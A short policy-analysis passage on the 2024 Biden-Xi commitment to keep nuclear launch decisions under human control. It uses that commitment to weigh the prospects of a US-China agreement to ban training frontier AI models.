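In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest thing to a matched AI restriction that the two countries have agreed on. Both governments included the commitment in their summaries of the meeting. American officials had been asking for it for some time, and the United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022.

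Beijing agreed to keep launch decisions under human control even though the United States was tightening its chip controls throughout that period, including another large round on 2 December, about two weeks after the meeting. Chip controls therefore do not rule out every agreement on AI. But this one required neither side to give up anything it wanted, since no general wants to hand a launch decision to a computer. The commitment leaves "human control" undefined and allows AI to detect incoming missiles or advise commanders. Neither country can check the other's compliance, so the commitment can work only if each side would keep to it anyway.

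A ban on training frontier models would require both governments to give up something they badly want. If leaders became convinced that they could not control a superintelligence, they might come to see it as they see a computer with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a ban would then be easier to agree on and keep. The evidence of 2026 suggests that neither president had yet reached that view. After the Lima meeting, the two governments took eighteen months to agree to open an AI dialogue and another four months to agree on a channel for incidents.
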